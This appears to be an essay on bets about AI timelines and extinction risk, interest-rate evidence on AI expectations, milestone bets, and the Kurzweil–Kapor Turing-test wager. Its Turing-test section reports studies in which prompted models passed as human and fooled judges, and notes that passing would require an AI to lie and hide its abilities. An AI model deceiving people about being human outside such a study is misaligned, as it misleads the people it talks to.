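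The bet between Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn is far more demanding. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organization of his choice, €20,000 adjusted for US inflation, due in January 2028. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) explains that most of his past donations had gone to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but that he had come to think animal welfare was a better cause.

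Grilo put the annual risk of human extinction at one in ten million. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom once it arrived. He put the chance that he would never have to repay at about 50%, which is above the 40% threshold and gives him an expected gain of about €2,000 in 2028 money. The 5% return and the 3.67 years come from Grilo's calculation. Grilo needed to expect at least 60% of the money back and expected about 90%.

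Colbourn wanted to bet much more. For nearly a year he had offered on X to take up to $250,000 and repay double after five years, but had found only one taker, for about $30. After the bet with Grilo became public, several forum users volunteered to bet against him, one for up to six figures. Colbourn said he was discussing further bets of roughly €10,000 with a couple of other people but was struggling to find a way to guarantee payment. Large bets were therefore scarce at least partly because of a lack of trust rather than a lack of people who disagreed with him. He also wanted an opponent who dismissed the risk from AI altogether, but most of the volunteers belonged to the effective altruism movement, where many people take it seriously.

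In 2026 Caplan accepted a bet with Colbourn on the same terms as Yudkowsky's but with a much shorter wait. Caplan paid $250 and should receive $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. He wrote that nobody else had tried to make this bet with him since 2017, although Colbourn said in 2024 that he had tried and failed to interest Caplan in one. Caplan considers the new bet a much better deal, since he will double his money in less than four years. He adds that people who fear AI should think the reverse, because AI has advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

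| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if the world survives | Due | Equivalent interest rate above inflation | Credence in doom needed if r is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky (2017) | $100 | $200 | January 2030 | 5.5% | 6% |
| Grilo–Colbourn (2024) | €10,000 | €20,000 | January 2028 | 21% | 40% |
| Caplan–Colbourn (2026) | $250 | $500 | January 2030 | at least 19% | about 40% |

All three bets are still open. Only the optimists can gain a reputation from them, because if the optimists lose, nobody will be alive to see it.

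### Loans, trust and collateral

A pessimist who wants money now could also borrow from a bank. He wouldn't have to repay the bank or the other bettor if the world ended, so he should choose whichever charges less, regardless of his credence in doom. Grilo's terms are equivalent to a loan at about 21% a year above inflation. One commenter told Colbourn he had made a bad bet, because he could have borrowed 10,000 and repaid roughly 15,000 after four years.

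Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, although he owned property and other investments. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he might lose the collateral. Even so, such a loan was probably cheaper than the bet with Grilo. His five-year offer on X, which works out at about 15% a year, was closer to what he would have paid elsewhere. He said his main motive was to show how serious he was. Publicity can make up for bad odds, so his acceptance doesn't prove that his credence was above 40%.

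The optimist has to worry about default, because a person who is nearly certain that the world will end has a reason to spend everything he has without planning for repayment. One commenter who was considering such bets said this risk made him wary. Colbourn rejected the idea of spending everything and not repaying. He said this sort of short-term thinking had created the danger from AI, and that he valued his reputation more than the sums at stake. Grilo trusted him partly because Colbourn had an altruistic reason for betting.

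Collateral would protect the optimist, but it can defeat the purpose of the bet. If a pessimist has to lock away 2X to receive X, he has less to spend before the end than if he had never bet. Yudkowsky raised this objection to Colbourn, and another commenter added that Colbourn would do better to give X of his own money to PauseAI. A house makes better collateral, because the owner can live in it or rent it out until the deadline. Colbourn offered one, but had heard a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. Prepaid bets work best when the pessimist is short of cash now and the optimist trusts him to have plenty later, which may be why there have been so few large ones.

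Caplan draws a harsher conclusion from how rarely pessimists go into debt. In his post on the 2026 bet, he says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy his final years, and that such people obviously would if they took their view seriously. The strength of this argument depends on how likely a person thinks extinction is and how soon he expects it. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction each year, and who values money as if it earned 5%, should borrow to spend only if the loan costs less than about 10.5% above inflation. Many unsecured loans cost more than that. Someone who shares Colbourn's estimate of 50% over 3.67 years should accept nearly any loan, since he should be willing to pay up to about 27%.

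Even people with very high credences have reasons not to borrow heavily. Someone at 50% still has an even chance of surviving with ruinous debts, and most people care more about avoiding that than about a few years of luxury. Colbourn found that lenders also look at income. And a pessimist may care mostly about the futures in which people survive, since planning makes little difference in the others.

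These replies explain why people don't throw lavish parties on credit, but they don't explain as well why more people don't borrow to fund work on AI safety. Colbourn thought that $10,000 given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than $19,000 given at the end of 2027. Someone who believes that should want to borrow for the cause even if he has no interest in luxuries. Caplan's observation is therefore some evidence that many pessimists are less sure of an early end than they sound. However, it is based only on his own acquaintances, and people who have borrowed heavily may not say so.

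### What short timelines should do to interest rates

The same reasoning applies to everyone who saves or borrows. In a forum post, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish gave the example of a person who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of going extinct within a year. If he borrows $10, he would be willing to repay as much as $20, because he sees only a 50% chance that he will have to repay. The loan is a prepaid bet in which the lender is the optimist. If many people thought this way, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise until enough people were willing to lend.

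People who expect vast wealth also have less reason to save, since they will be rich anyway. Economists combine the two effects in the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including for the chance that they won't live to see it), g is the growth rate, and σ is how strongly people prefer to keep their consumption steady over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, a common benchmark for an economy transformed by AI, implies a rate of 31%.

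Chow and colleagues assumed that transformative AI had a yearly probability of arriving that started at 2% and rose to 4%, based on a 2022 forecast by Cotra. They also assumed that, once it arrived, it had a 15% chance of causing extinction and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30%. With these assumptions, their model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%.

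Shorter timelines had much larger effects. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and a 50% chance by 2032 would have added 6.5. Real rates in the data had never exceeded 5%. The rate hardly depended on whether AI would be good or bad, rising only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the chance of extinction went from zero to 100%.

Chow and colleagues concluded that either short timelines were wrong or the bond market was. Someone who believes the market is wrong can bet that interest rates will rise, for example by selling long-term government bonds short. Bond prices fall when rates rise, so the short seller can buy the bonds back for less. A fund holding bonds with an effective duration of 20 years would lose about 60% of its value if rates rose by three percentage points. But this trade pays only if investors change their minds while there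 is still time to spend the profits. Like a long prediction-market contract, it could also tie up capital for years. Borrowing avoids both problems because the borrower has the money from the start.

Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), tested the link between growth and interest rates. They used inflation-linked bonds, whose yields measure real rates fairly directly, and forecasts from 89 countries. Real rates were higher where forecasters expected more growth, and higher real rates tended to precede faster growth. They had to extrapolate from ordinary changes of about a percentage point to a growth rate of 30%. They had much less evidence that fear of extinction raises rates. Their best evidence came from studies of individuals, such as one in Malawi in which people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

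### Do bond traders think about AI?

One commenter called the argument a trap for people who regard market prices as slightly mystical. He argued that a price can only combine what traders have thought about, so it can't reflect the chance of transformative AI if they haven't considered it. Others replied that anyone who noticed such a large mistake could profit from it, so it shouldn't last. That reply is weaker for bets that take decades to pay off. Another commenter pointed out that Jane Street, a trading firm where many people read about AI risk, doesn't make bets on interest rates that could last several years.

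Commenters also argued over early 2020 as a test case. US stocks began to fall on 20 February, two weeks after some members of the forum started stocking up for the pandemic. But in a forecasting contest in mid-January, only one participant gave the virus more than even odds of killing 10,000 people. The market was perhaps a few weeks behind the most worried amateurs on a threat that soon became obvious, and it's much harder to say how far behind it could be on AI.

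Economists have also questioned whether the prospect of growth must raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" covers more than one thing. Chow and colleagues themselves accept several exceptions. If AI makes the future more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. If AI keeps producing new goods that people badly want, extra money will stay valuable even to the rich, so people will have no reason to save less today.

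Two models by one economist show how much the effect on interest rates depends on the assumptions. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumed that people who are wealthy when AI arrives will control more of the automated labor. People therefore compete to build wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% otherwise. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents his newer model, in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% but the risk-free rate falls to near zero. In models of this kind, the gains go largely to owners of risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less.

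### Bond yields when new models come out

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at whether interest rates move when investors learn something about AI, which let them avoid the question of how high rates ought to be. In the July 2026 version of the paper, they examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. To see how often similar movements would occur by chance, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates from the same years.

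Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. When Andrews and Farboodi looked at the 15 trading days on either side of a release, and corrected for having tested many kinds of bonds, a change this large had about a 4% probability of arising by chance. With 30 days on either side, the probability was 13%, which is not statistically significant.

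They also divided the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for AGI earlier or later around the same time. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, for which the corrected probabilities were 0.7% and 4%. This is the best evidence that bond investors respond to AI progress, but they seem to respond in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues predicted.

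In a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release lowered either investors' expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure would add up to about 1.5 points. Chow and colleagues assume growth of only 1.8% a year without transformative AI, so investors would have to think that three years of AI progress had eliminated most of that growth. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including Maresca's and that AI may make US government debt safer by improving the public finances.

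The results also depend on which releases are studied. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 models, adding many whose weights anyone can download. Yields fell by roughly ten basis points around releases of closed models and rose by about the same amount around releases of open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. He found no meaningful difference between releases where Metaculus forecasters had moved their AGI date earlier and those where they had moved it later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's result. Investors may care more about who will profit from AI than about how soon it arrives. But with so many releases in three years, the periods around them overlap heavily, and the timing of other economic news could explain part of either pattern.

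Interest rates have risen since Chow and colleagues wrote their post, but AI doesn't seem to be the reason. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural rate of interest, which is the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but over the three-day periods around AI releases it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, depending on the estimate. This method would miss any changes in investors' views about AI between releases. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and the rest remains unexplained.

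The one-point rise, even if AI caused all of it, is about what Chow and colleagues' model predicts for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. For a 50% chance within five years, the model predicts a rise of 13 points. In March 2026, on the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

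Central bankers also disagree about whether AI will push interest rates up or down. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, who modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, and Stephen Miran argue that AI will hold down costs and inflation, which would let the Fed keep rates lower.

The disagreement is about the effect of growth. In every type of model that Chow and colleagues reviewed, a higher chance that everyone will die raises real interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not see. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors don't expect AI to kill everyone soon. They are weaker evidence that investors don't expect AI to make the world rich. Both inferences are about what investors believe, and investors may have thought about the question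 much less than Grilo and Colbourn did.

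## Choosing a milestone that measures the disagreement

Interest rates respond to many things besides AI, such as government deficits, but two people betting against each other can choose an event that depends mainly on AI. The event has to be narrow enough for someone to check, and they usually disagree about something much broader, such as whether AI will transform the world within a few years. They therefore bet on a milestone, a specific achievement that stands in for the broader claim. AI can reach the milestone even if the broader claim is false, and vice versa.

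Call the larger claim C and the milestone M. A person's credence in the milestone is

P(M) = P(M if C) × P(C) + P(M if not C) × (1 − P(C)).

A believer might give C a 30% chance and a skeptic 5%, while both think AI has a 95% chance of reaching the milestone if C is true and a 60% chance if C is false. The believer then gives the milestone about a 71% chance, and the skeptic about 62%. They disagree by 25 points about C but by only about 9 about the milestone, and at even odds both would bet that AI will reach it. If it does, the skeptic should raise his probability for C from 5% to only about 8%.

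A milestone separates the two sides best when it is very likely if C is true and very unlikely otherwise. Such milestones tend to be so close to C that AI reaches them only when the disagreement is nearly settled. Easier milestones give bettors evidence sooner, but that evidence is weaker.

Wording causes trouble too, even for a forecaster who writes her own milestone. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI systems proved dozens of esoteric theorems, she decided her prediction had failed. But proving a theorem good enough for a top journal is different from publishing it there, and when she scored the prediction in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the result more ambiguous than she had assumed.

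### Two milestones out of seven

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and urged the leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound the alarm. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both study AI progress, thought this was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 that AI would reach at most one of seven milestones by a deadline, so they would lose if it reached two.

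They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026. For 1 January 2030, the believer had to stake $3 to win $1. Believers would therefore expect to profit only if they were more than 50% confident that AI would reach at least two milestones by the first date, or more than 75% confident that it would by the second. Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on 2030.

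Barnett went back over all seven milestones some months later and was shocked at how poorly he had reasoned about nearly every one.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing scores 25%, and 80% wouldn't show high competence | Reached in substance |
| One model trained with more than 10^30 operations, or on hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices | Computing power was doubling every six months, and the trend led easily past this | Unclear, as companies rarely publish costs |
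| More than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, with no calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods | Reached |
| More than 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, with one attempt each | Incorrect code could pass the benchmark's checks | Reached in substance |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than he had heard | Reached in 2025 |
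| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed | Still suspects he was right | Apparently not reached |
| Tesla's self-driving software making fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime | Apparently not reached |

The "two out of seven" rule made most of this list irrelevant. The result depended on when AI reached the second-easiest milestone, so adding a dishwashing robot didn't make the bet safer for the skeptics. If each milestone independently had a 25% chance of happening in time, AI would reach at least two of them about 55% of the time. The milestones aren't independent, because general progress in AI would help with most of them, so the true figure would probably be lower. But a skeptic could easily think each milestone unlikely and still be more likely than not to lose an even-money bet.

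Marcus and Brundage made the opposite choice by requiring eight of the ten tasks. The outcome of their bet depends on the third-hardest task, so the easy ones hardly matter.

### Did the odds contradict the claim?

A commenter objected that Barnett and Besiroglu had answered a claim of about 30% probability with a bet that a believer should take only if they put the probability above 70%. Someone could fully agree with the original post and still turn down the 2030 bet.

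The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose a believer gives dangerous AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and is certain that it would meet at least two of the milestones. To reach the required 75%, he must also think there is a 64% chance that AI will meet two milestones if dangerous AI does not arrive, since 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.64 is about 0.75. The criticized post did not give an estimate of that chance.

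Barnett replied that the milestones fell so far short of AGI that the post's author should give them much more than 30%. He also pointed to the even-odds offer for 2026. That offer was a more direct challenge, but most of the post's three-to-seven-year window, 2025 to 2029, came after the 2026 deadline.

The post's author, who soon retracted it, hesitated for a different reason. The author imagined AI becoming dangerous through extremely capable software engineering, with little improvement in its grasp of the physical world. In that future AI would probably pass MMLU and APPS, and perhaps the mathematics milestones, but it might never be able to wash dishes. Barnett said he would be baffled if AGI could be imminent while there were still no good self-driving cars, dishwashing robots or AI that did well on mathematics word problems. They disagreed about which abilities would come first as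 well as about dates, and the list mixed the two questions.

Other readers complained that the bettors seemed to have short timelines themselves, because anyone offering even odds on these milestones by 2026 expected rapid progress. Barnett answered that he saw a huge gap between AI doing well on benchmarks and AI reshaping the economy. He had chosen benchmarks because people on both sides of that question could accept them. He also put his chance of losing the 2030 bet above 50%, but took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

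The poor return was a further deterrent. One commenter calculated that a believer who took the 2030 bet would tie up money for eight years to gain at most 33%, less than he could expect from an index fund. Barnett and Besiroglu had offered to split the bet into a series of two-year contracts, which would have eased the problem somewhat.

### The 2023 concessions

Barnett's confidence fell within months. After a new model did far better on MATH than earlier ones, he looked through the problems, which he had not done before betting. Many were routine, and some were so simple that an ordinary mathematics program could solve them. The previous best score of 6.9%, which had made the benchmark look hard, came from a version of GPT-2, a small and outdated model. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, mostly because MATH had turned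 out to be easy. Those are the break-even probabilities for the two bets.

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, when he hadn't yet lost but thought he very likely would. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December and has since bet on the fast side of another wager. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett said he made the mistake because his timelines had been too long and he hadn't noticed that he would lose if past trends continued.

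They would have lost anyway. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that AI passed the MATH threshold and that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think met the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, scoring 35 out of 42. Those two milestones were enough for both deadlines. AI is also well past the level the MMLU and APPS milestones were meant to capture, though after the concessions nobody had to check the exact terms, such as the score in each of MMLU's 57 subjects.

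The dishwashing and driving milestones had strict terms. The robot had to make errors in fewer than 1% of full tests, starting from a natural arrangement of dishes, and take less than 120% of the average human time. Tesla had to publish an error rate that counted every mistake a human driver prevented. But this strictness matters less to AI's failure to meet the terms than its progress at physical work, which has been much slower than its progress at symbolic work. The original post anticipated that gap.

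After Barnett conceded, another commenter argued that he should now accept the claim he had bet against and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett declined. His median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. His median for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He also thought regulation or war could cause long delays.

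Barnett was right that the inference didn't follow. If AI was likely to reach two milestones whether or not it was about to become dangerous, reaching them was weak evidence of danger. But reaching them did remove one argument against short timelines, because slow progress on all seven would have been good evidence that AGI was far away. A shift of 23 years is also large for someone who mainly learned that the tests had been too easy.

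### Betting on growth itself

Barnett's main doubt was about the economy, and in August 2026 five people made a bet that directly addresses it. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast side wins if US real GDP per person, which normally grows by about 2% a year, rises by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 in total on the fast side. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them, so the fast side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%.

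Much of the agreement closes loopholes. The bettors measure growth against the highest earlier quarter that is at least a year old, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. The population count includes only humans, even if official statistics someday count AI systems as people. If the first figures show growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for a later estimate. Once they have settled, further revisions don't change the outcome.

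P(M if not C) is close to zero, because it is hard to think of anything except transformative AI that could make the US economy grow so fast. A win for the fast side would therefore be very strong evidence for its view. A loss would be weaker evidence against it, because even if AI could do nearly all intellectual work by 2032, regulation, electricity shortages or slow adoption could still hold growth to 8%.

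The bettors may also have to wait more than seven years, but they settle as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter, when money is probably still useful. If people's spending had risen by only 15%, a dollar would be worth about 13% less to them under the common assumption about the value of money described earlier, a much smaller loss than in Karnofsky's bet.

### Five pictures

A milestone can also be too specific. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet $100 against a commenter called Vitor on compositionality in AI images, meaning the ability to combine the parts of a scene as a description specifies. DALL-E 2, then a leading image generator, usually included the right objects but could combine them wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of a fox. Alexander thought slightly better models would fix this. Vitor thought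 it reflected a fundamental limitation, the lack of an internal model of the world, and that overcoming it might require something close to full human-level AI.

They agreed to test the best image generator available on 1 June 2025 with five prompts:

1. A library scene in stained glass, in which a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth.
2. An oil painting set in a factory, where a man looks at a cat that is wearing a top hat.
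3. Digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
4. A 3D render of a fox with lipstick on, held by an astronaut in space.
5. Pixel art of a cathedral interior, where a farmer holds a red basketball.

The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one image was correct in every detail. If the two bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

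Three months later, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen had produced what he considered correct images of the cat, the llama and the basketball. Because Imagen did not generate images of people, he had replaced all the humans with robots, and he made allowances for a robot farmer that was recognizable as a farmer mainly by its small hat.

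Readers protested, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labeling company Surge, asked his professional labelers to judge the images. The labelers accepted only the cat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. The result depended on what counts as a bell, a farmer and red, even though the milestone had seemed concrete.

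Chen judged again in January 2024 and gave DALL-E 3 two out of five, one short of the three Alexander needed. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) had reached a 90% probability that a model would satisfy Chen in 2023. In December 2024 Alexander would have given Imagen 3 a three, while *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on LessWrong, gave it four. Alexander couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet run.

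Alexander reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o got all five right on the first attempt on 1 June 2025. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the ball red given the picture's yellow tint.

The ten attempts per prompt made the test easier than it looked. A model that drew each scene correctly one time in ten would get at least one correct image in ten attempts about 65% of the time, and would succeed on three or more of the five prompts about 77% of the time. Alexander himself later thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some pictures right by coincidence. GPT-4o's five first-attempt successes are much stronger evidence of skill than the terms required.

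Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but not that AI had mastered compositionality. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he objected that the prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained their models on them, and that success on a few prompts doesn't show a general ability. He asked GPT-4o for a line of five characters that included a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. He found half a dozen such failures in less than an hour and offered a new bet that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

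Alexander had also reported that GPT-4o couldn't quite draw a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline and a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once. He thought AI still had a limit on how much it could combine, but that the limit had risen a lot.

Marcus also found that GPT-4o could follow a new prompt, correctly drawing a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. The model had evidently learned something more general than five memorized pictures, but it still fell well short of a person's ability to follow any description. Bettors could have measured that ability better by having Gwern write new prompts on the day of the test and counting how many of ten images were correct.

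The bet still worked quite well for the two people who made it. Vitor had predicted that ordinary progress would not fix this kind of failure, and it did within three years. Marcus was defending a different claim, and he had declined to take part in 2022 because he thought the bet was stupid. A milestone has to measure the disagreement between the bettors, and onlookers who disagree about something else can learn much less from the result.

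### The Turing test bet for 2029

When Marcus and others challenged Musk to a bet in 2022, Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host it alongside one from 2002, according to Marcus and Wadhwa. In the earlier bet, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 wager was the first on the foundation's site, Long Bets, and the winner chooses a charity to receive the proceeds.

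In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses by text with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. Kapor and Kurzweil both treated it as a measure of human-level intelligence. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor reasoned that a computer would have to communicate by text at least as competently as a person to pass. Turing left many details open, so the bettors had to write a protocol, which *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out.

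Each bettor appoints one member of a committee, and those two choose a third whose views are in between. The committee picks three judges and three people, whom the judges must not know, to compete with the computer. Each judge interviews all four candidates for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours. The candidates may invent their life stories.

The computer must then convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three human candidates. The committee must run at least three such trials in a session, but the general rules don't set the number the computer must pass.

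The ranking condition is harder to meet than it sounds. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet the condition in only 9 trials out of 16. A computer exactly as convincing as an average person would therefore fail almost half the time, and to pass reliably it would have to seem more human than most people do.

AI has already done that in shorter conversations. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI model at the same time. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the actual human. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. Both models had been told to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without that persona, they were picked 36% and 38% of the time, respectively,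 according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

Jones and Bergen later extended the conversations to fifteen minutes. In *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, Dolan (2026) reports that judges then picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. LLaMa-3.1 had scored the same in five-minute conversations, so the ten extra minutes don't seem to have helped the judges much. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 had in five minutes, but that could be because they are different models.

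When Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) removed the time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, only one participant in 37 games at a New Zealand university mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. Participants took more than five minutes on average to decide, and Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short limits may explain the earlier passes. However, GPT-4-Turbo is older than all the models that passed, which may explain the difference just as well. *Cultural Competence in Context* (September 2026) reported on 36 games in Finnish, a language the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, which is about as accurate as guessing.

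None of this settles the wager, because nobody appears to have run a session under the 2002 rules. In 2014, the organizers of a test in England announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its mistakes. Kurzweil said he had not won, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). The later tests are far more rigorous, but participants who divide five minutes between two conversations spend about two and a half minutes on each, compared with two hours for a judge under the 2002 rules.

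Forecasters disagreed in autumn 2025 about whether an AI would pass the Turing test before 2030. Metaculus forecasters gave it an 85% chance on a question Barnett posted in 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Manifold traders gave it only a 52–55% chance in two markets listed alongside *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*.

Some of the doubt had little to do with intelligence. In the comments on *AGI When?*, another Manifold market, one trader argued that Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules because nobody will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires. An AI would also have to hide how much faster it can calculate and how much more it knows than any person. GPT-4.5 needed only a prompt to deceive people for five minutes, so special training may be unnecessary. But sustaining a false identity for two hours against a determined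 judge is harder, and AI companies have little commercial reason to build a system that does it well.

Bergen said of his own results that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" instead of intelligence. People recognized the humans partly by their typing errors and gaps in knowledge. When Kurzweil and Kapor made the bet, it was reasonable to assume that a computer able to impersonate a person for two hours would be about as intelligent as one. AI has since surpassed most people at mathematics and programming, whether or not it can impersonate one for that long. Unless he concedes, Kapor could win in 2029 because no company entered a suitable system, even if AI is by then far more capable than the test was meant to detect.

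## What people did when bets were settled

Kapor may be able to win in 2029 by holding Kurzweil to the exact rules, and many people who bet on AI could do the same when they seem to be losing. The mathematician Daniel Litt instead conceded a bet about AI's mathematical ability in August 2026, more than three and a half years before the deadline, although he thought AI had not yet done what the terms required.

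### Number theory for $100,000 a paper

On 9 March 2025 Litt, who works on number theory and algebraic geometry at the University of Toronto, posted a parody of AI hype. In the discussion, he said that AI would probably be doing high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades. Litt told Be Giant that Tamay Besiroglu expected it sooner and proposed a bet. Besiroglu had conceded the seven-milestone bet of 2022 as a skeptic, but was now arguing for faster progress.

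Besiroglu (2025) published the terms on Manifold in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. He wins if the best AI models in March 2030 can write number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 issues of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. The AI must do new research on its own, without detailed mathematical guidance, and use at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt decides whether it has succeeded.

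Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750, so Litt would break even on average if AI had a 75% chance of falling short. Litt mainly doubted that AI would work autonomously. He thought it would quite likely be involved in a paper of that standard by 2030, but was quite unlikely to produce one alone.

Litt was the only judge of a bet he had made himself, which seems like a serious flaw, but he reduced the problem by explaining in the comments how he would rule. He would expect AI to be able to write such papers repeatedly, because the bet was a proxy for whether the best models had an absolute advantage over top mathematicians. He thought an autonomous AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis should be enough on its own, though. He also said he would lean towards Besiroglu if the situation was unclear. Others evidently trusted him too, as *2025 in AI predictions* records a $1,000 bet between two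 other people that depends entirely on whether Litt says, at the end of 2030, that AI has generated any interesting mathematics.

### Litt's change of mind

After AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, Litt said the result did not put an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison 2025). He pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He allowed that the remaining obstacles might be overcome soon, and the Riemann proof came sixteen months later.

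By February 2026 Litt expected to lose. In a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, he wrote that he had slowly shortened his timelines over the previous year and had been poorly calibrated even about existing models. He thought his poor calibration had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content, which was mostly cautious. He also said that a difference of a few years mattered little to the long-term future of mathematical research.

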